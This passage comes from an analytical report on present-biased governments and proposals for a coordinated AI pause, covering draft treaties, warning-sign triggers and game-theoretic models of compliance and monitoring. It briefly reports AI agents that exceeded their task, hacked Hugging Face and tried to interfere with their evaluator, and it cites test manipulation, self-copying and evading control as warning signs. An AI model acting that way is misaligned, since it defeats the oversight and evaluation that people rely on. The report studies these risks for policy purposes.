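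The evidence on regulators is even less direct. Hepburn, Duncan and Papachristodoulou (2010), in *Behavioural Economics, Hyperbolic Discounting and Environmental Policy*, model a regulator who sets fishing levels and repeatedly revises the plan. If the regulator is naive and doesn't foresee these revisions, the stock can collapse even though no plan called for it. But they did not measure any regulator's preferences, and poor estimates of the stock or pressure to protect fishing jobs could also explain collapses like that of Canadian cod.

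### Cooperation when the reward comes later

A laboratory experiment can change the date of a reward and hold everything else constant. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could contribute 0, 2 or 4 euros to a common account. If the group contributed 120 euros in total, half of its members' combined money, each member earned a further reward of 45 euros. If the group fell short, its members were very likely to lose the reward.

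| When the reward came | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| The next day | 7 of 10 |
| Seven weeks later | 4 of 11 |
| As trees planted for the benefit of future generations | 0 of 11 |

A player who contributed half and reached the target would finish with 65 euros, compared with 40 for keeping everything and losing the reward. Players therefore had a strong incentive to cooperate in the first two conditions, yet more groups failed when the delay was seven weeks. With so few groups, however, a difference this large between those two conditions would arise by chance about one time in five.

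The tree condition produced a much clearer result, but it changed who received the reward as well as when. Players had to give up their own money for strangers, so limited generosity could explain the failures without any discounting. The seven-week condition matches present bias more closely, but steady impatience or doubt that the experimenters would pay could also have reduced contributions.

The delay in the experiment also differs from the one in most treaty models. The players paid immediately for a later benefit, whereas a delayed obligation postpones the cost as well. The results are therefore evidence about whether states will act when an obligation comes due, but not about whether they will sign. A closer test would ask groups to commit to contributions that start weeks later, then let them vote to postpone when the start date arrives.

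### What a missed deadline can prove

A government that misses a deadline may be present-biased, or its circumstances may have changed. In the 10-and-12 example, a government with a β of 0.75 values acting on the due date at -1. A government with no present bias also values it at -1 if the measure turns out to cost 13 instead of 10, or if a rival's actions reduce the benefit to 9. In all three cases the government refuses to act, and an observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell which case it is.

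In the chemical weapons case, costs and information changed as destroying the weapons proved harder than the drafters had assumed. Rivals' conduct matters most in security treaties. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, citing the military threat from Russia. Some had belonged for two decades and had long since destroyed their stockpiles. Their departure looks like a response to new danger, and present bias isn't needed to explain it.

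Compliance is equally ambiguous, because a present-biased government can keep a promise if the consequences of breaking it would be bad enough. The textile importers met their final deadline, but they left most of the work to the last day.

A government's preferences for later periods are more informative. The present-biased government in the example still values acting next period at 1.5, while the other two value it at -1 if their new circumstances persist. A present-biased government should therefore ask to relax the duty due now but keep the later ones, or even tighten them. A government that has learned the whole project is a mistake should want to relax both current and later duties.

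Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened a distant obligation in 2007, when they moved developing countries' deadline for phasing out HCFCs, an older group of coolants, from 2040 to 2030. The first limit under the new schedule was still more than five years away. Present-biased governments would welcome this change because their successors would bear most of the cost, but patient governments would also welcome it if substitutes had become cheaper. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what the same governments wanted at the time for both near and distant obligations, and what they expected those obligations to cost.

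## What do proposals for a coordinated AI pause ask of states, and when?

By early December 2026, no group of states had agreed to pause AI development, so the proposals exist only as drafts, speeches and pledges. Most aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. They differ most in when states' obligations would begin. Some would halt development now, others would wait for a warning sign, and a few set a date.

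### Proposals to halt now

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to recruit every other state.

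Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Several existing models took more than this to train, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need none. People could keep using older models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

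A limit on operations weakens over time because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

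Members would also have to keep every large cluster of AI chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft counts its deadlines from the date the treaty enters into force.

| Time | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| On entry into force | Members stop training runs above the limit |
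| Within 120 days | Members find their large chip clusters, move them to declared facilities and register them |
| At least every 90 days afterwards | Members update the register |
| Every three years | All members may attend a review conference |
| 12 months before withdrawal | The departing state gives notice |

To check compliance, members would use satellites, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. They could also demand to inspect a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each state. But each such inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

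The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other members. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues say that the halt might last decades, and that members might lift it once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed on which methods work. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.)

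Under the draft, a state may withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same condition but requires 90 days' notice. During its year of notice, the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, or if a state that never joined did so, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these attacks as narrow and targeted, and notes that the draft does not oblige members to enforce the ban on outsiders.

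Scher and colleagues also sketch a slower route to the same treaty, which they present as one possible path rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then exchange information each year and announce large training runs in advance. Next, while negotiating limits, they would test ways to check how chips are used. The full ban would come in the fourth of six stages, and no stage has a date.

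Another group of proposals comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Under its plan, *A Narrow Path*, countries would immediately introduce laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until those institutions were in place before working on powerful AI that people can control. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would limit the computing power that anyone could use to develop an AI system.

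*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the magazine *Persuasion* in June 2026, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members would prevent its development on their territory and could respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. The article gives no rules for withdrawal or amendment. ControlAI has asked Canada to negotiate a similar ban.

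A much shorter public statement, issued in October 2025, has attracted broader support. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence institute, counts over 800 prominent signers, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Miotti, Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, who advised American presidents from opposing parties, both supported the call.

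On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Who would act | How long the ban would last | Who or what would check compliance |
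|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Individual countries, then international institutions | 20 years for the first phase | An international oversight system |
| 2025 statement | Not specified | Until scientists agree that development is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Miotti | The United States, then all treaty members | No end date | Tracking of chip supplies and satellite images of data centres |
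| Sanders bill | The United States alone | Permanently | A new federal department |

### Proposals to halt at a warning sign

Other proposals would let development continue until something goes wrong or seems about to. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when they appear, rather than try to negotiate a permanent speed limit.

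The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the brake to work before a system can copy itself or evade control, because by then it may be too late to intervene. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that both countries prefer to comply.

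Policy researchers call such a promise an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argues that people can agree on these commitments even if they disagree about whether the danger is close, because they only have to agree on what should happen if a particular situation arises.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a related approach called "Off Switch and Halt". States would first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, and later decide whether to begin a worldwide halt.

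Scher and colleagues doubt that states can safely wait for a threshold before pausing. Developers cannot reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so they might pass the threshold before anyone notices. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive checks. The number of chips also grows every year, and governments may build secret data centres while states wait.

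Some researchers want a longer slowdown instead of a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan by six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. They would slow research, require AI companies to be more open, and distribute power among more companies and countries, so that superintelligence arrives over perhaps a decade. This would spread the burden of restraint over many years.

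### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said publicly that AI development was moving too fast and called for "pacing the frontier". He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace by the end of the day.

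The call came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. Wagman writes that the agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

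Amodei proposed action within companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including with China. The firmest promise was about action within companies. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that the companies would choose the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so the results would not reassure a rival company or government. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

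The UN General Assembly opened its main debate ten days later. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, summarises that week. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

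On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better reporting of incidents. Aguirre went further and called on every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and immediately halt the most dangerous work, especially on systems that improve themselves. Countries would close their markets to companies that did not meet basic safety requirements, so a country could start without waiting for a treaty.

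### The American and Chinese governments

Trump's speech continued an existing policy. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global control of AI. But the administration does intervene in AI at home. Miotti reports that it set up voluntary reviews of models before their release and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable both.

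China has been more open than the United States to international AI bodies. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation that would coordinate rules and help more countries use the technology, but his proposal did not include a halt. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one. The two governments did reach a narrower agreement on AI in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

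### Promises that come with a date

The clearest deadlines apply to companies rather than states. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to specify in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

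The pledge was voluntary, and not every company kept it. By March 2025, it had twenty signatories, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. METR counted only publication, which is much easier than stopping work on a profitable model.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps do not limit how powerful a model a company may train, and the accord is domestic, so it places no duty on any other state.

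The nearest date for states comes from a campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched in September 2025 and asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Segerie, one of its organisers, accepts that the text mostly describes the problem and that the next step is to propose specific limits. The date is therefore a deadline for negotiators, and no government has obligations that start then.

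### Why some people reject a pause

Many opponents think the danger is too small or too uncertain to justify a pause. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, most researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw less than a 10 percent chance that AI that outperforms people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 38 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance is far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power or other hazardous industries.

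A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that any slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would exempt some specialised systems, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, but this wouldn't preserve benefits that depend on more capable general models.

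The usual objection to a pause in Washington is that China would win. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Most proposals ask both countries to stop, but the objection still applies if one side can cheat. Landemore and Tang think that each country would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, so the main obstacle is doubt about whether the other will keep to it. Opponents who expect a decisive advantage from being first would not accept that both countries have this preference.

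Verification may not remove this doubt. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips by its size and power use, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Research is harder still to monitor, since a few people with ordinary computers could be working on a new method.

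Enforcement also carries risks. Governments could use the power to monitor chips and researchers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more. Members of their treaty would also agree not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as aggression, but a non-member would not have agreed to this and might retaliate.

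Other critics accept the danger but think a decades-long halt is unnecessary. Some AI companies hope to use AI to do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause at the right moment might be enough. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. Others would rather strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, as societies have done with other dangerous technologies. That could fail if attackers get the new tools before the defences are ready.

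Some people also distrust those asking for the pause, because a company near the front of a race could gain from rules that stop others from catching up. Wagman considers this suspicion reasonable, but finds it harder to sustain since the Hugging Face incident and since Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race to build self-improving AI.

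## What do the models imply for a coordinated AI pause?

Economists developed the models in the earlier sections to study pollution, fish stocks and public deficits. To apply them to an AI pause, we have to decide what each parameter stands for, and some parameters fit badly.

Nobody appears to have published a model of an AI treaty between present-biased states. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) studies AI in public administration rather than treaties. It argues that even a well-meaning government that expects to lose office may expand the use of AI before the safeguards are ready. Models of AI races treat each state as one decision-maker with steady preferences. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists the American four-year election cycle among the factors its model omits.

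### What the parameters would stand for

In the models, a member is a state whose restraint matters to the others. An AI pause would have two such members for now, the United States and China, because computing power and talent are so concentrated there. Other states could sign, but most would be promising not to do something they cannot yet do. A few, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, matter for enforcement because they make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

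The spillover ratio depends on which harm the pause is meant to prevent. If people lose control of an AI system, every state suffers, so the ratio is close to 1. Fraud and lost jobs are more domestic, so a pause motivated by them would have a lower ratio. In a military rivalry, the ratio is above 1 if one state's progress endangers its rival more than itself.

The reversion probability q is the chance that the other state notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it then responds. If both chances are 70 percent, q is 49 percent. It would be lower for a breach that uses only a small cluster or a new training method.

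The length of a period is the hardest parameter to apply to a pause, because the models use it for both the time until another party may take office and the time until other members respond to a breach. In the United States, a change of party is up to four years away, while a response to a breach could take days or years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, δ over a four-year term is 0.89, close to the 0.9 used earlier. This assumes that the government expects the race to still be undecided at the end of the term. If it sees a 10 percent chance each year that the race will end regardless of the treaty, δ falls to about 0.58.

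If present bias comes from electoral turnover, the United States and China probably differ in β. The β of 0.75 in the earlier example would fit an American party with an even chance of holding office later. China removed the term limit on its presidency in 2018, so its β may be closer to 0.975, the value for a ruler with a 95 percent chance of staying in office. Chinese leaders could still be present-biased for other reasons.

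### Would two states keep a pause?

If the harm is purely global, the participation limit is three for every β. Two states are within that limit, so the question is whether they comply. The table shows what a government gains or loses by permanently breaking the treaty when δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5. It uses the earlier global example, in which business as usual is an effort of 10 and each unit of effort prevents harm worth 10 in each state.

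| β | Effort required | Current period | Each later period if the other state carries on | Each later period if it reverts | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 50 | -50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 75 | 55 | -67 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 112.5 | 60 | -90 | -22.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 450 | 75 | -225 | -225 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 4,050 | 90 | -810 | 810 |

The government complies when the total is negative, which happens if β is between about 0.26 and 0.85. In every row, it would gain from a breach if the other state carried on as before. Its wish to bind its successors is therefore never enough to make it comply, and compliance always depends on the other state's response. In a mostly domestic problem, that wish can be enough.

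The range of β changes quickly with q.

| Reversion probability (q) | Values of β that allow compliance if a breach is permanent | If a breach lasts one period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0.28 or higher |
| 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.69 | 0.25 or higher |
| 0.5 | 0.26 to 0.85 | 0.22 or higher |
| 0.55 | 0.23 to 0.99 | 0.20 or higher |
| 0.6 | 0.20 or higher | 0.19 or higher |
| 0.75 | 0.15 or higher | 0.15 or higher |

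If a breach is permanent, no value of β is enough when q is below about 0.42, and a government without present bias complies once q reaches about 0.56. Present bias therefore determines whether a government complies only in a narrow range of q. As with larger coalitions, better inspections would matter more than any plausible difference in β.

The range of β that works also depends on the spillover ratio. With q at 0.5, the range widens to between 0.18 and 0.93 if the ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is 2, because each state's progress mainly threatens its rival, no β works. With a third leading AI state, a purely global treaty would also have no workable β unless q were at least 0.51.

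These figures also depend on δ. Harstad and Kessler's condition implies that present bias can help two states keep a purely global treaty only if δ is above two thirds. If δ is 0.58, as in a race that may soon be over, a government without present bias needs a q of 0.86, and one with a β of 0.8 needs a q of 0.94.

A quick response helps deter a breach because the government that broke the treaty is still in office when the response comes. In the table, a government with a β of 0.8 gains 112.5 in the period of the breach, because the other state reverts only in the next one. The gain would fall to 37.5 if the other state reverted halfway through the term, and to zero if it reverted after a quarter of the term, even before counting any later loss. An American president who broke the pause in the first year would therefore have little to gain if the other side was sure to notice and respond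 within that year.

A pause also requires roughly the same thing of both states, whereas a deep treaty would require more of the more biased one. Suppose both must make the same effort, a breach is permanent, and q is 0.5. In Harstad and Kessler's model, a government with a β of 0.75 would then keep a treaty that required an effort of up to 27.4, while one with a β of 0.975 would keep a treaty that required up to 19.7. The limit is lower for the government with secure tenure because it has less reason to want its successors bound. If turnover is the main source of present bias, a treaty that relies on the wish to bind successors would benefit Washington more than Beijing.

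### Does the fishing model fit AI better?

Alderborn and Marín-Solano find that present bias can help states cooperate even when they share a problem completely. Their formulas imply that, for two states fishing the same sea with g and δ at 0.95, the gain from a larger stock is 1.4 times the loss from catching a smaller share of it if β is 1, and 2.7 times if β is 0.5. The two states cooperate in both cases, but the biased ones would lose more by stopping.

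The fishing model's account of harm fits AI better than Harstad and Kessler's. In the fishing model, an extra fleet does more damage when the others are already fishing hard, and AI risk probably also rises faster the further developers push beyond what they can control.

But the fishing model fits a treaty limit poorly. Its members choose their catch again each period, and they can never agree on a catch of zero. A fixed ceiling on training runs is more like the fixed duties in Harstad and Kessler's model. In the fishing model, the other fleet also learns at once that a state has left the coalition and adjusts its catch in the same period. A state that trained a model in secret would not trigger that response, so the fishing model offers little reassurance about secret cheating, which is the main doubt about two AI states.

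### How long should the start be delayed?

A delay makes a present-biased government more willing to sign only if the obligation falls on a later government. The current American presidential term ends in January 2029. If a pause were agreed in early 2027 and started a year later, it would start in the same term, so the signing government, not its successor, would bear the immediate costs. A two-year delay would barely push the start into the next term.

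However, AI may become uncontrollable before the pause begins, which would make the pause pointless. Suppose there is some chance of this each year, the signing government has two years left, β is 0.75 and δ is 1. If the pause has the costs and benefits of the 10-and-12 measure, its value to that government is as follows.

| Start of the pause | 20 percent chance of danger each year | 40 percent chance each year |
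|---|---|---|
| After 1 year, in the same term | -0.8 | -0.6 |
| After 2 years, in the next term | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| After 5 years | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The best date is therefore the first one after the next change of government, but waiting even that long makes the pause less valuable. A government without present bias would value an immediate pause at 2, and at a 20 percent yearly risk a two-year delay would reduce this to 1.28. Negotiators of most environmental treaties can choose a convenient date because the loss from waiting is modest, whereas the delay that makes an AI pause acceptable may also remove most of its value.

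Even with a longer delay, the government that signs the agreement may still be in office when the pause begins. In *Plan A* by Larsen and colleagues, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. An American president who took office in January 2029 and won re-election would still be in office in 2035. AI could change completely in those six years, but a first-term president confident of re-election might still expect to bear the burden of the pause.

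The terms of the pause can also go out of date before it starts. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, achieving the same training result would take one ninth as many operations two years after signature, and 1/243 as many after five years. A treaty with a delayed start would need a limit that tightens automatically, or negotiators would have to agree on a new one just as the burden became immediate.

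Developers would also have an incentive to speed up before the start date, because the pause would freeze each state's position. The Kigali Amendment gave larger quotas to states that used more HFCs in its baseline years, but a lead in AI could be worth far more than a larger quota. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related pattern without a fixed start date. A developer that is ahead and already beyond the safe level may race a little further before pausing to let its rival catch up.

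### How a trigger differs from a date

A trigger makes the start of the pause depend on the danger instead of a fixed date, but it can occur during any government's term, including that of the government that signs. Suppose a trigger for the 10-and-12 measure is certain to occur eventually. With β at 0.75 and δ at 1, signing is worth -1 to the current government if the trigger occurs in its term and 1.5 if the trigger occurs later.

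| Chance of the trigger each year | Value with four years left | Value with one year left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 20 percent | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 40 percent | -0.68 | 0.50 |

A government that expects the trigger soon is less willing to sign, unless it also expects to benefit much more from the pause. The best time to negotiate a triggered pause is late in a government's term, while the trigger still seems some way off.

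Of the published models, Fudenberg and Koh's comes closest to a trigger. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to full speed, while a safety threshold moves forward at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. They can avoid the risk by advancing only as fast as the threshold does. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

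Whether this "pacing" is an equilibrium depends on the disaster rate, which they summarise as the constant rate that would give racing the same value. In one example, safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing is then an equilibrium if the rate is at least 0.5 per unit of time, but racing is also an equilibrium unless the rate exceeds 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, with the same profits, these cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth by matching the pace of safety research. A higher discount rate favours racing if the risk grows with distance from the safety threshold. The model does not include present bias, which would probably have a similar effect because it also reduces the weight on later risks.

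Both firms in that model can see exactly where the threshold is, but governments could not. Wagman's proposed warning signs include movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Two states could measure chip purchases fairly well, but they might argue for months about whether an AI system had become harder to oversee.

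Present bias gives both governments a reason to conclude that the trigger has not occurred. If they agree, they have postponed the pause without amending the treaty, and neither will accuse the other of a breach. If they disagree, one may continue development and call it a difference of interpretation. A state that is behind could also declare the trigger early to stop the leader. Such disputes make a response less certain, and if q falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as a result, the two-state treaty with a permanent breach fails at every β.

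### A breach that brings a lasting lead

Harstad and Kessler's condition assumes that the other members can return to business as usual on equal terms after a breach. That may be wrong for an AI pause, because a state that secretly trains a more capable AI system might gain a permanent advantage over other states, whereas a state that skips a year of emission cuts does not.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that ends when one of two states develops AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In each round, each state chooses either a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. If one state speeds up, the other can respond by speeding up from the next round, but only if the race hasn't ended. Cooperation is therefore easier when the final breakthrough is unlikely in any one round.

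For example, suppose that speeding up alone adds 2 to a state's expected prize and that the shared harm from a risky breakthrough is 1. While the race continues, each state earns 1 per round if both keep to the baseline pace, 1.5 if it alone speeds up, and 0.8 if both speed up. Abraham and colleagues' formula implies that the threat of permanent racing sustains cooperation only if the chance of a breakthrough is below about 43 percent per round. If states need two years to detect a breach, a round lasts two years, and the limit is roughly 25 percent per year.

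If cheating is detected late, the cheater can keep a lead that its rival cannot remove by responding. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden systems, a firm that races while its rival paces extends its lead until the rival finds out. If discovery takes a year and safety advances at half speed, the cheater is ahead by half a year of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead when both race. Both firms therefore keep pacing only if discovery is quick enough or the disaster risk is so high that neither wants to race anyway.

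Gan applies the same idea to a pause between two states, one of which is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, the trailing state would need 12 months to catch up. Both states keep acquiring chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project catches up faster the later it starts. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The leader therefore has less and less time to respond, although nothing visible has changed.

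Monitoring can deter cheating without being nearly certain to detect it. In Gan's example, each state values a kept pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0, so a 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. But as the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find breaches faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either state gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If restarting development after discovering a breach took two months, the pause could last only 10.9 months. *Plan A*'s five-year pause is longer than all of these limits, though Gan stresses that the payoffs are illustrative.

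Present bias shortens the pause further if governments pay for monitoring first and benefit later. With a β of 0.75, a government would spend three quarters as much on inspections. Gan's formulas then imply that the pause is sustainable for about 10 months instead of 18.9. If a government also leaves the inspections to its successor, β no longer affects the comparison, but nobody inspects during the delay.

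If the state behind has the same computing power as the leader, it catches up even sooner, in 4.4 months, and no pause can start at Gan's basic monitoring cost. Halving that cost would make a pause possible. An agreement to restrict chips or slow the spread of research might therefore be more useful before a pause than after one has begun.

Treaties also differ in how much a breach raises a state's chance of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of agreements by this increase. It notes that an agreement based on verification may at first look less stable, because a state can suddenly stop complying and resume development. Limits built into the chips could make that harder. This suggests that a treaty should reduce what a state can do right after it leaves, as well as punish it for leaving.

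### Irreversible and disputed harm

An AI disaster might be impossible to undo, which makes postponement more dangerous but can also make governments less willing to postpone. In the earlier joint-postponement example, acting now is worth 1.25 and acting next period is worth 3.75. Suppose that waiting brings a 20 percent chance of an irreversible loss in the next period, after which the measure is worthless. The members act on time if they value that loss at about 12 or more. If the chance is 5 percent, they must value it at about 62 or more, roughly four times the measure's benefit of 15.

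A very high risk can also undermine the threat to resume racing if the other state breaks the pause, because a state may prefer letting its rival go ahead to a race between two unsafe programmes. In Gan's scenario, racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a completed three-year pause. The leader's threat to resume is not believable until safety research has continued for 6.1 months. At the basic monitoring cost, the pause is then sustainable only until month 10.4. Cooperation would be more valuable if both states had promised the same safety research during the pause and could verify it. In Gan's basic case, the pause would then last 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

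Governments also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Roussel and colleagues compare the cost of losing control with the value of winning the race safely. They assume that a race carries a 15 percent risk of disaster and that the winner takes everything. If two states are equally advanced and the outcome is fairly predictable, their formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does, once it puts the cost at more than 1.6 times the value of winning. Above 8.9 times, it will pause even if the other races. Between the two figures, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, so they need to trust each other in order to pause.

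Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma of this kind, because the decisive power that makes superintelligence attractive would also make the race dangerous. Besides the risk of losing control, they expect a race to increase the risk of great-power war and to undermine liberal democracy. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. But governments will find these arguments persuasive only if they believe the danger is real.

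The leading state would need less persuasion to pause than the state behind it. If the leader would win 73 percent of races in which both took the same precautions, Roussel and colleagues' first figure falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the state behind. The leader can pause and still probably win, while the other state needs to take fewer precautions to overtake it.

Present bias matters here only if victory and disaster fall at different times. If both come after the next change of government, β applies to both and cancels out. If a government expects victory during its own term and disaster later, a β of 0.75 raises the figure for equal states from 1.6 to 2.1, so the government would need to fear disaster more before it agreed to pause.

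### Comparing an immediate, a dated and a triggered pause

| Stage | Immediate pause | Dated pause | Triggered pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Needs a government that will bear the cost itself | Easiest if the date falls just after the next change of government | Easiest if the trigger seems unlikely in the current term |
| Ratification | The legislature votes on an immediate cost | The vote has to come well before the date | The vote has to come before the trigger looks close |
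| Compliance | The government that signed usually begins the pause | A successor has to begin it | Whoever is in office has to begin it, after a possible dispute |
| Joint postponement | Less likely at first, but later governments may relax the limits | The members can move the date | The members can deny that the trigger has occurred |

An immediate pause avoids the preference reversal between signature and the first duty, so a state that signs probably intends to comply. But fewer governments would sign. In the 10-and-12 example, a government with a β of 0.75 accepts an immediate duty only if its benefit is above 13.3, instead of 10. A government that expects a disaster within its own term might put the benefit well above this threshold, and its present bias would then not change its decision. Many later governments would still have to uphold a halt that lasts for decades, and each would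 bear a new immediate cost.

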